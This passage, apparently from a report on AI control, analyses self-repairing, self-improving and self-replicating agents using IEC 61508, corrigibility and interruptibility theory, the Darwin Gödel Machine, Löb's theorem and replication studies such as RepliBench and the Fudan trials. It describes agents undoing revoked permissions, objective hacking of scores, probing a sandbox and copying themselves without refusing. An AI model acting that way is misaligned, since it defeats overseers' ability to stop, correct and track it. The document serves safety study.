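Safety engineers are wary of this kind of repair. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 Part 3, which covers software, grades AI fault correction as "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. It is neutral at SIL 1, according to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices. Dynamic reconfiguration seems to have the same grades.

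A textbook chapter by Lundteigen, in *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, goes further and says that the 2010 edition does not permit AI. That seems too strong, because the same chapter explains that designers may use a technique graded "not recommended" if they justify it. Lundteigen makes a better case for caution, which is that reviewers can't check an AI system's code in the usual way and a safety system has to perform as specified every time. But Part 7 of the standard, as quoted by Analog Devices, says that AI can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in diverse channels, which are separate parts of a system that do the same job by different means.

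A third edition of IEC 61508 is close. DPS's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a status page from the Albanian standards body, shows the final text registered on 1 June 2026, with the 2010 edition still in force. The draft scope of Part 1, which BSI published, includes the Class I technology of TR 5469, and Class II only in combination with the extra requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, so the new edition will cover AI much more directly. The 2025 draft of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the annex for choosing techniques, but the public outline gives only the annex's title. Until the new edition appears, designers have to work from the 2010 grades.

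### Hidden faults and changed configurations

One reason for the caution is that quick repairs can hide a worsening fault. Suppose a failing disk makes the agent crash every 100 hours instead of every 1,000. If each repair takes ten hours, availability drops from 99.0% to 90.9%, and the staff will notice. If each repair takes 0.1 hours, availability drops from 99.99% to 99.9%, and they probably won't. The disk keeps deteriorating until it causes a failure that the agent can't repair.

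In a guide for assessors, the 61508 Association (2023) therefore looks for software that announces faults as well as detecting and managing them. Lundteigen describes how process plants record and classify each failure, then use the records to recalculate failure rates regularly. The company could similarly make its agent log every self-repair as a failure. It could then monitor the number of repairs per thousand hours, which in this example rises tenfold while availability barely changes.

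Repairs can also alter a system that the company has already tested. The 61508 Association expects engineers to analyse the effects of every software change before making it, get it approved and keep a record, and it expects their tools to prevent unauthorised changes. An agent that patches itself skips most of these steps. IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) warns that AI adds complexity, which can harm a system's integrity, especially when someone has to modify the system in service. It calls configuration management (tracking and controlling every version of every part) essential.

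Most of the company's test results still apply after an agent reinstalls the version that was tested, but an agent that writes a new patch needs retesting. As a reasonable compromise, engineers can approve and test a short list of repairs in advance, such as restarting a service or reinstalling a known version, and let the agent choose only from that list. If nothing on the list works, the agent stops and calls someone. The company then has to accept some ten-hour repairs, and it still has to find a state in which the agent can safely wait.

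Repair also makes containment harder, because a program that can restart services, reinstall software and restore files needs much wider access than one that only pays invoices. The company can give those powers to a separate repair program, as in IBM's design, but then someone has to limit what the agent can make that program do.

### When a revoked permission looks like an outage

To the agent, a login that the company has revoked looks the same as one that has stopped working because the login server crashed. An agent that repairs whatever blocks its task, in this case paying suppliers, may respond to both in the same way, without any wish to escape control.

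Suppose the agent loses access to something 200 times a year, 190 times because of an outage and ten times because the company deliberately cut it off. An agent that always assumes an outage is right 95% of the time, but wrong every time the company tries to intervene.

The agent can even undo an intervention by accident. If it restores yesterday's configuration to fix a corrupted file, it may bring back a permission that the company withdrew this morning. Kephart and Chess wanted systems to put instructions through extra checks if they seemed inconsistent, implausible or dangerous. These checks are a sensible defence against fraud, but a sudden, legitimate order to stop paying every supplier would probably trigger them too.

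Safety engineers settle this ambiguity in favour of stopping, whereas the self-repairing agent treats an intervention as a possible fault. The emergency-stop circuit on a press usually carries a current for as long as the press is allowed to run. Pressing the button breaks the circuit and stops the press, and so does a cut wire. Lundteigen's checklist for assessors includes whether a safety system's outputs stay in a safe state until a reset.

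The company can copy the press by making the agent stop and ask whenever it loses a permission. If each query costs £20 in staff time and delay, 200 queries a year cost £4,000, which is worth paying if overriding one of the ten deliberate decisions would do more than £400 of damage on average. Better records would make the queries quicker to settle. Pan and colleagues want a long-running agent's records, including its permissions and credentials, to show the authority behind each item. Denying the agent the power to restore permissions is safer still, because a wrong diagnosis then leads only to a failed attempt.

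Self-repair sometimes helps the controller. If the network link that carries the company's stop command fails, the agent is in ISO/IEC's "out of control state" until the link works again. An agent that can restore the link itself shortens that period.

### Learning from interruptions

Even an agent with no repair routine might learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. In its example, a warehouse robot earns more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, people switch the robot off and carry it inside. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay indoors, which nobody intended.

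They call an agent safely interruptible if it comes to behave as well as it could in a world with no further interruptions. Such an agent learns neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. Q-learning, a standard method, has this property under certain conditions. It keeps an estimate *Q(s, a)* of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in situation *s*. After receiving a reward *r* and arriving in situation *s′*, it adjusts the estimate:

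$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

α sets the speed of learning, and γ sets the weight of future rewards. The term with the maximum uses the best action available in the new situation, even if a person forces the robot to do something else there, so the interruption doesn't make the earlier action look worse. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the robot takes next, so interruptions bias it. Orseau and Armstrong remove this bias by giving Sarsa the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

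The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite number of situations and an agent that keeps trying every action in each one. Interruptions can become almost certain over time, but only slowly enough to allow this exploration. They must also replace the agent's actions without changing how the world responds or what the rewards are. The company's agent doesn't learn from a table of situations, and nobody could let it try every action on a live bank account. The result also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted. If its makers told it to restore every lost connection, it will try to do so, whatever it has learned.

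### A stop button that nobody mends

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though most goals give an agent some reason to resist. Such an agent should tolerate shutdown, avoid deceiving its makers, and repair safety measures that break, or at least report them. Self-repair of this kind is part of being controllable.

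Their formal model has one button. The agent takes an action *a*, sees whether someone has pressed the button, and acts again. It has a normal goal $U_N$ and a shutdown goal $U_S$, which rewards it for switching off. One proposal, utility indifference, combines the two:

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S+f(a) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

The correction *f(a)* is the normal score the agent could expect after action *a* if the button is not pressed, minus the shutdown score it could expect if the button is pressed. This exactly offsets the score the agent would lose by being stopped.

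Suppose finishing the job is worth 100 points to the agent, stopping is worth 0, and there is a 30% chance that the button will be pressed. Without the correction, the agent expects 70 points if it leaves the button alone. If it loses 5 points by disabling the button, it expects 95, so it disables it. With the correction, the agent expects 100 points if it leaves the button alone and still 95 if it disables it, so it leaves the button alone.

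But suppose the button is already broken, and the agent gets 99 points if it repairs the button and 100 if it ignores it. The agent will ignore it. Compensation removes the agent's reason to keep the button working as well as its reason to resist it. Soares and colleagues found a similar problem when an agent builds other agents, since it has no reason to make them obey the button. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

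The model also assumes that the agent can tell whether someone has pressed the button. The company's agent often can't, because the button may be a revoked login that looks like a crashed server. Even a perfectly indifferent agent could undo the company's decision by mistake and log the repair as a success.

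## Self-improvement: when the running system is no longer the tested one

When the company's agent reinstalls last week's invoice reader, it restores a system the company has already tested, but an improvement creates one the company hasn't tested. Suppose the agent notices that one supplier's invoices take it longest, writes a small program to read that supplier's format, and uses the program from then on. It now works faster, but it processed the 3,000 correct invoices in its record before it had the program.

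### Four kinds of self-improvement

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes an agent as a trained model together with a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent improves itself when it produces a change to either part and keeps it. This covers four rather different situations, and testers have a better chance of keeping up in some than in others:

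| Kind of improvement | What changes | When people can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning in use | Memory or the model's weights, a little at a time | While the system is already working |
| Rewriting tools and instructions | The scaffold | Before the new version starts, if the agent waits |
| Helping to train a successor | A new model replaces the old one | Before release |
| A loop in which each gain speeds the next | Any of these | In less time each round |

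In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), a robot learned while in use, practising largely on its own. Over five runs, its average success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%. A typical six-hour run contained 456 attempts, and the longest stretch without human help was 48 minutes. Test results from the start of a run would have been out of date by the end.

An agent built on a language model can learn during use without retraining, for example by keeping notes on each supplier. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies agents that meet each task only once and may be unable to retry it. The company's payments are like this because the agent can learn from a wrong payment only after making it.

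An agent that writes itself a new tool changes more abruptly, but it leaves a file that someone can read. When a model helps to train its successor, for example by writing training code or examples, the old model is unchanged and the developer can hold the new one back for testing. But the new model is a different system, so very little of the evidence about the old one applies to it.

Repeated improvement becomes a loop only if each gain makes the next one come sooner. Getting better at invoices won't help the company's agent improve itself faster, but getting better at coding might help a coding agent do so, since rewriting its own software is a coding job.

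### Why test results expire

A change that improves one ability can damage another. *RSI-Env* (2026) gave an agent different instructions for improving itself and then tested it on several benchmarks. GPQA Diamond has difficult science questions, and SimpleQA has short factual ones:

| Instruction | GPQA Diamond | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting version) | 65.2% | 82.0% |
| Improve in general | 73.2% | 77.2% |
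| Improve knowledge | 53.0% | 88.0% |

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. But anyone who relied on the starting version's science score after the agent had worked on its knowledge would have overestimated the agent's new score by 12 points. In the run with the general instruction, the agent gained its eight points on science by changing only its scaffold, so a check for changes to the model would have missed what had changed.

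Pan and colleagues recommend retesting whatever a change affects. For systems that change themselves, they propose treating every update the system keeps as a repair. Each update gets a version number and independent tests, and engineers compare the failures before and after it. A person confirms any change with serious consequences. The tests have to be independent because a system may raise its score by learning to exploit the scoring rather than by getting better at the work.

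This is a sound rule, but an expensive one. Suppose each update has a 1% chance of adding a serious fault, independently of the others. The chance that 100 updates add at least one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 63\%$$

An agent that updates itself every night gets there in a little over three months. If the company tests each update and catches nine serious faults in ten, the chance falls to about 10%. (The formula counts only the faults that updates add. Some updates will also remove old ones, so the agent may still be getting better on average.)

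The company can rerun old invoices through each new version overnight, which should catch most crude mistakes. But it can't rerun how a supplier would reply to the new version's emails, and an agent that has tuned itself on the old invoices will do better on them than on new ones. New invoices are better evidence, but only 1,000 arrive each month. The company would need three months without an error to support a claim of fewer than one wrong invoice in 1,000.

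Comparing failures before and after an update takes even longer. Suppose an update halves the error rate from one invoice in 1,000 to one in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 47,000 invoices from each version, or nearly four years' worth. The comparison Pan and colleagues recommend can therefore detect a very large rise in errors in a small company's records, but not a modest change in either direction.

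Releasing updates in batches helps somewhat. Four releases a year with 25 changes each can contain as many faults as 100 releases with one change each, but the company has time to test each release for much longer. Some evidence also remains valid across versions. The bank's payment cap limits the hundredth version of the agent as it limited the first, provided no update can alter the agent's access. A company that can't keep up with requalification can still keep that cap in place.

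The rule covers only updates that the system keeps, not changes that the agent tries and then drops. If the agent tries a new payment routine on ten real invoices and then abandons it, ten payments may be wrong even though there is no new version to requalify. Trials should therefore run on copies of the data, with no connection to the bank.

### Changes approved in advance

Makers of medical software have long faced a slower version of this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, US law has allowed the manufacturer to instead submit a predetermined change control plan for the FDA to authorise along with the device. Under FDA guidance, the plan should describe the planned changes, give a protocol for developing, testing and releasing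 them, and assess their benefits and risks. Changes that follow the authorised plan need no further application.

For example, a plan for software that looks for fractures in X-rays might allow retraining on images from a new scanner, as long as the software still finds 95% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The plan could not allow the software to start looking for tumours, because the software has to stay within its intended use.

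The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". A change after sale is substantial if the manufacturer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act exempts changes that the manufacturer determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

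So a manufacturer can avoid a fresh review under either set of rules by planning the change. The main difference is that the FDA authorises the plan, while under the AI Act manufacturers do the assessment themselves for most of the listed high-risk uses.

Both approaches can allow learning in use if the manufacturer has specified in advance what will change and how to test it. The FDA's guidance even covers updates that software installs automatically. The makers of the press's vision model could likewise retrain it every night on that day's images and require each new version to pass a fixed test before the morning shift. They would choose the training procedure and the test, though not the weights that each night's training produces.

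The approach fits much less well when the system decides what to change. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and a plan that allows any change the agent thinks will help is neither limited nor specific. A company could instead plan for a class of changes. It might let the agent rewrite its invoice reader any number of times, provided each version passes a fixed test, and forbid all other changes. That seems workable because an invoice reader has a narrow job and a clear test. No such test exists for the agent's general instructions, because rewriting them could affect everything the agent does.

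The AI Act also gives the manufacturer's duties to a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system. When an agent rewrites itself on a customer's servers, it is unclear who made the modification. The vendor is the natural candidate because it built the agent's ability to rewrite itself, but the customer may have supplied the data and the goal that led to the change.

Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, objects that many rules on self-improvement depend only on whether someone has retrained the model. A coding agent can also rewrite the software around the model, called the scaffold, while the weights stay frozen. The paper proposes an experiment to test whether this lets an agent keep improving, but does not run it. The objection applies to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, under which a company that modifies another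 developer's model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Rewriting a scaffold involves no training, so it doesn't count towards that threshold. The objection doesn't apply to "substantial modification", which covers any change to the system.

### A proof before every rewrite

A plan made in advance limits the changes a system can make. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had a more ambitious idea, published in 2003, which was to let a system change anything about itself but only after proving that the change is beneficial. He named it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel. It works like this:

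1. The machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal, which is to maximise expected future reward.
2. While it works on the task, the search program looks for a proof that switching to some new program *p* now would bring more reward than carrying on:

$$u(\text{switch to }p\text{ now})>u(\text{keep the present program})$$

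3. When it finds such a proof, it switches. The new program can replace every part of the old one, including the search for proofs.

The value of keeping the present program includes the chance of finding a better rewrite later. A proof of the inequality therefore also shows that waiting would not be better, which prevents the machine from accepting a small gain that rules out a larger one.

The guarantee depends on the axioms. If the company's goal mentions only the hosting bill, a Gödel machine could prove that deleting the backups increases its reward, and then rewrite itself to delete them faster. It would keep this flawed goal through every change.

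Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) say in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that, in practice, most changes to an AI system cannot be proved beneficial without restrictive assumptions. Their example is a testing tool that helps an agent in one setup but confuses it in another. Whether the tool helps depends on the task and on how the underlying model was trained, and no one has axioms for either.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

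Even with perfect axioms, self-improvement faces a difficulty in principle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) considers an agent that acts only when it can prove the action is safe. The agent is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule but finds proofs faster. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, just as programmers can't predict every move of a chess program that plays better than they do. It therefore has to approve the successor on general grounds, without checking each action.

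Let *T* be the set of axioms and rules that both of them use. The agent would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor takes an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So every action the successor takes will be safe.

The second step looks harmless, but the agent has to prove it within *T*. For each action, *T* would have to prove the statement "if *T* proves that this action is safe, then it is safe". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed when this is possible. If *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ" for some statement φ, then *T* already proves φ itself:

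$$T\vdash(\Box\varphi\rightarrow\varphi)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad T\vdash\varphi$$

Here $T\vdash\varphi$ means that *T* proves φ, and $\Box\varphi$ is the statement, written in the language of *T*, that *T* proves φ.

So if the agent could justify the second step for every action, *T* would prove that every action is safe, and the agent would approve any action, including deleting the only copy of the accounts.

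Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose *T* proves "if *T* proves φ, then φ". Adding the axiom "φ is false" to *T* gives a larger theory that can prove that *T* doesn't prove φ. The larger theory is inconsistent only if *T* proves φ, so it can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it must then be inconsistent, and therefore *T* proves φ.

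The agent can get around this by giving its successor weaker axioms, because a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is trustworthy. But then each generation has to be weaker than the one before, so an agent that starts with a hundred levels of trust will run out after a hundred rewrites. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this weakening, though they regard the underlying puzzle as only partly solved. They left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should decide which changes to accept.

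The obstacle applies only to agents that insist on proof, which nobody builds, and even those agents can approve a rewrite whose behaviour they can check completely, such as a faster way of sorting a list. An agent that works from evidence can be 99% confident in its successor without contradiction. But proof was supposed to preserve the guarantee over any number of changes, and 99% confidence doesn't do that. If the agent is right 99 times in 100, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 changes is again 63%.

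### Agents that rewrote their own software

Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one simple coding agent and keeps an archive of every version that can still edit code. In each round it picks a parent from the archive, favouring versions with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes one new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version then attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.

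The system ran for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. For example, the system improved the tool that edits files and learned to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best one.

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
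| SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks from the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, all tasks | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, running on o3-mini instead | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, for the agent developed on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, for the agent developed on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The last four rows suggest that the agents really became better at coding, since the improvements carried over to other models and to a benchmark that was not used in the search. Zhang and colleagues also tried a version in which the original agent made all the changes. Performance improved at first but soon levelled off, so the improved agents seem to have been better at improving agents too.

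The Polyglot results also show why requalification needs fresh tests. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the full set. With so few tasks, the gap could be chance. Even so, a gap in this direction is expected, because the highest scorer among dozens of versions is usually lucky as well as good.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to try to fix a fault in the model, which sometimes described the results of tests it had never run. They scored each version on how well it prevented this. The system found real solutions, but one version raised its score without solving the problem, a failure they call "objective hacking". This happened even though the measure was designed specifically to detect the fault, so a company that lets its agent adopt any change that improves a score should expect objective hacking too.

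Zhang and colleagues ran all of this in isolated environments with time limits and found no sign of harmful behaviour. They also kept the model and the rules for choosing parents fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to make changes.

The first agent in that study was deliberately basic, so it had a lot of room to improve. In *SelfSearch* (2026), an agent based on a DeepSeek model solved 81.7% of its SWE-bench Verified tasks at the start and 86.7% after ten generations. This removed about a quarter of its failures, compared with three eighths for the Darwin Gödel Machine. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent based on the same model improved from 65.2% to 73.0%.

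In *CyberEvolver*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to cybersecurity with an agent that revises its own scaffold after each failed attempt at a task. They tested it with four openly available models on security puzzles and simulated attacks, and it solved 13.6% more on average than the agent it started from. According to the project page, the original agent had 16 tries at each task, so the gain isn't simply due to repeated attempts. The improved agent also used 17.5% fewer tokens on average.

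*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* counts this work among its early evidence on separate abilities that could lead to a loss of control, and that seems the right weight. An agent that revises itself after each failure is searching for a method that works, so random tests of a guard are poor evidence of whether the guard would stop it. But these tasks give the agent a clear signal when it succeeds. The company's agent rarely gets one, since it doesn't find out whether a supplier resented an email.

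Other results are less impressive. In *RSIGym* (2026), Claude Opus 5 improved a smaller model's scaffold by fixing plain defects, such as accepting unchecked claims that a job was finished. Most of the gain came with the first rewrite, and later versions scored about the same. When Qwen3.8-27B ran experiments to improve itself, it made no overall gain. In another run, an agent without internet access trained nine new versions of a model, but none was better than the original. That agent also tried something its sandbox did not permit and was blocked.

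### When each gain speeds the next

Bobadilla-Suarez would predict this levelling off after one rewrite for an agent with a fixed set of possible changes, because the agent uses up the good ones and then gets diminishing returns. AI companies can make many more changes, because they can also alter the model, its data and its training.

They already use AI for much of this work. OpenAI estimates that the share of its longer research tasks that agents complete at least doubled between March and October 2026. The company is reporting on its own products, and the completed tasks may not be the ones that limit progress.

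Such help may or may not produce a runaway loop. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems alone are enough to speed up AI progress, with no growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. Its economic model has three main quantities. *A* is algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. $\dot A$ is the rate at which *A* improves, and *C* is the capability of the resulting models.

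Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They may make the next discovery harder, because researchers have already found the easy ones, or easier. They also produce more capable models, which can help with the research. Economists measure each effect as an elasticity ε, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates by itself if

$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

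The first term is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. The second is the effect of better algorithms on capability, multiplied by the effect of capability on research.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the direct effect is 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency raises capability by 0.5%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.8%. The total is $0.4+0.5\times0.8=0.8$. Doubling efficiency then raises the rate of discovery by only 74%, so efficiency's percentage growth rate falls by 13% and progress gradually slows, even though AI is helping throughout. If AI becomes more useful, so that a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 1.4%, the total is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency then raises the growth rate by about 7%, and the next doubling comes sooner.

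In this model, growth could accelerate for a while with people still doing part of the research. An AI could also do all the research itself without growth accelerating, if ideas became harder to find fast enough. This differs from the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to real data by measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They calculate that each extra point on the index would have to raise AI research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point multiplies productivity by about 2.4, compared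 with about 4 for a 15% gain.

They conclude that AI progress is probably not accelerating by itself yet, but that the 9% has been rising and a self-sustaining acceleration is possible in the near future. The estimate is rough because it depends on what engineers report about their own speed, and because writing code faster doesn't help much if a project is waiting for experiments to finish. Shortages of computing power, data or human judgement could each weaken the loop. So could narrow progress, where AI gets better at improving benchmark scores but not at much else.

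AI-assisted development can make control harder even if the self-improvement loop doesn't sustain itself. Suppose a developer needs six weeks to test a new model properly, and AI help cuts the time between new models from six months to four weeks. The developer then has to delay releases, test less or give some of the testing to AI. According to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that current methods of supervising a stronger model with a weaker one become less effective as the stronger model improves. A developer that hands testing to AI to save time would then need to requalify the AI tester as well.

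## Self-replication: when there are many copies to control

If an agent improves itself, its company has a new system to test, but if it replicates itself, the company has to keep track of several systems, some of which may be running where the company can't reach them.

### Von Neumann's machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. A machine that builds from a plan seems to need a plan of everything it contains, including the plan, which would then have to contain a plan of itself, and so on for ever. Von Neumann avoided this with a machine of four parts:

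1. The constructor builds any machine from a description of it.
2. The copier duplicates a description without acting on it.
3. The controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the duplicate into the new machine.
4. The description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller, but not itself.

Hintze (2026) explains in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that the machine uses its description twice, once as instructions for building the offspring and once as something to copy into it. If a copying error changes the description without breaking the machine, later generations inherit the change.

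Self-replication is easier for an AI agent than for von Neumann's machine, because the server the agent runs on can already copy files and start programs. The agent's files are its description, so copying them duplicates the description, and starting the copy produces another running agent.

### Three kinds of copying

Suppose the company's agent saves a backup of its own files. The backup can't pay anyone until something starts it, so this is copying but not yet self-replication.

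At the end of the month, the agent might start a second instance of itself on the company's servers to get through the invoices. This is replication, but it can also be a reasonable way to do the job. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for replication by asking agents to balance the load on a busy service, where running extra instances is an obvious solution. Replication becomes a problem if the agent ignores a limit on how many instances it may run.

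The agent might also use somebody else's login to keep a copy running on a computer that the company doesn't control. Only this kind of copy keeps running if the company shuts down its own server, since the two instances there stop and the backup stays inert.

### Growing, dying out and hiding

Whether outside copies become a lasting problem depends largely on *R*, the average number of copies that each copy makes before it stops running. If *R* is at most 1, the line of copies eventually dies out, unless every copy makes exactly one successor, in which case the line continues forever without growing. At $R=0.9$, one copy leads to an average of ten in total, including itself.

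If *R* is above 1, the line can grow without limit, but it can also die out early by bad luck. Suppose the number of further copies follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events. At $R=1.2$, about 30% of copies then make no further copies at all. Let *q* be the probability that the line from one copy dies out. This happens only if the line from each of its own copies dies out too, so

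$$q=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\frac{e^{-R}R^k}{k!}\,q^k=e^{-R(1-q)}$$

For $R=1.2$, the smallest solution is about 0.69, so a single line dies out more often than not. A company that sees one outside copy disappear has therefore learned little about whether the next one will. The probability that ten independent lines all die out is only $0.69^{10}$, or about 0.02.

If 1,000 copies are running and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one, it will miss about ten on average, and its chance of finding them all is $0.99^{1000}$, or about one in 23,000. To have a 95% chance of finding them all, the search would need about a 99.995% chance of finding each copy.

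A second search as good as the first would leave an average of 0.1 copies if its misses were independent of the first's. They probably wouldn't be, because a copy that survives the first search may be on a machine that nobody thinks to check, and the second search could miss it for the same reason.

If the ten survivors each start a line with $R=1.2$, there is a 98% chance that at least one line keeps growing. But the searchers can also lower $R$. If they stop slightly more than one in six new copies before they spread, $R$ falls below 1 and the survivors die out even if no one finds them. The remaining copies can still do damage in the meantime. This also assumes that $R$ doesn't otherwise change, and copies that improve themselves might raise it.

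### What copies do to reliability and predictability

Copies also create a risk when they stay under the company's control. 100 instances of an agent share every fault, just as presses running the same vision model do, so they can all fail in the same week. Recovering from 100 bad payment runs at once is much harder than recovering from one a month, even if the average number of failures is the same.

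Identical copies make testing faster, because evidence about one applies to all of them. The company's single agent needs three months to process 3,000 invoices, while 100 instances, each working at the same rate, would take about a day. A repair to the shared fault also fixes every copy that receives it, but the company can't update copies outside its reach.

Testing one instance doesn't show how several will behave together. Two instances might both pay the same overdue invoice, even though each is doing what was correct when it was tested alone. Ten instances form 45 pairs in which one could interfere with the other, and 100 instances form 4,950.

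The copies may not stay identical. If each instance keeps its own notes on suppliers, two that were identical in January may treat the same invoice differently by June.

In principle, copies can diverge much further if the copying is imperfect. Hintze built tiny language models that reproduced by writing out a program, which then trained the next model. Of the 20 offspring in each of three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and every error in the rest was fatal. When Hintze added text that had no effect on how the program ran, a harmless error appeared in that text and passed to later generations.

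In another of these experiments, the models copied their own weights with small random changes. Some populations accumulated faults and died out, while others evolved to stop making changes at all. Hintze concludes that models that copy their weights may limit their own evolution, because selection favours accurate copying, and exact copying removes the variation that further evolution needs. This is mildly reassuring about current large models, because computers can copy their files exactly. However, the finding does not cover differences in the models' notes, which copies can also pass on.

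### Limits that multiply

A limit on each copy is weaker than a limit on all of them together. If each copy of the company's agent can spend £20,000 a month, ten copies can spend £200,000. If the bank instead caps the whole account at £20,000 a month, that is the most they can spend together, however many copies there are.

The guard that suspends an agent after three refusals gets weaker in the same way. If each instance gets three attempts before suspension, the chance that the guard misses at least one forbidden payment rises from 0.3% with one instance to about 26% with 100, unless it counts refusals across all of them.

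The company also needs to know how many instances it has. The companion report to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes traceable identity among its principles for managing agents. The company could apply this principle by giving each instance a separate login that expires every evening unless an employee renews it. An uncounted instance would then lose its access even if nobody finds it. This doesn't stop an outside copy that has found other resources, but it does keep that copy out of the company's bank account.

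### Tests of the separate steps

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can replicate and, less often, whether they would try. RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, divides the ability into 20 groups of tasks, which cover obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, setting up on a new computer and staying there.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. This measure is generous, because a model with a 7% chance of solving a task on each attempt has about a 50% chance of solving it at least once in ten.

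AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* follows 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best on simplified versions of the early steps, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on a new computer and keep access to it.

AISI considers current models unlikely to replicate in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance of completing each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't show that a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered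 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) also stresses that these are controlled tests, not real-world use.

### Tests of the whole process

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested replication from start to finish. They told two AI systems, built on the openly available models Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to replicate themselves as a running instance on the local device. A trial succeeded if the system produced a separate running copy with the same functions without human help. The Llama system succeeded in five of ten trials and the Qwen system in nine of ten, and neither ever refused. In one failed trial, the system shut down its own model because of a suspected conflict with the copy.

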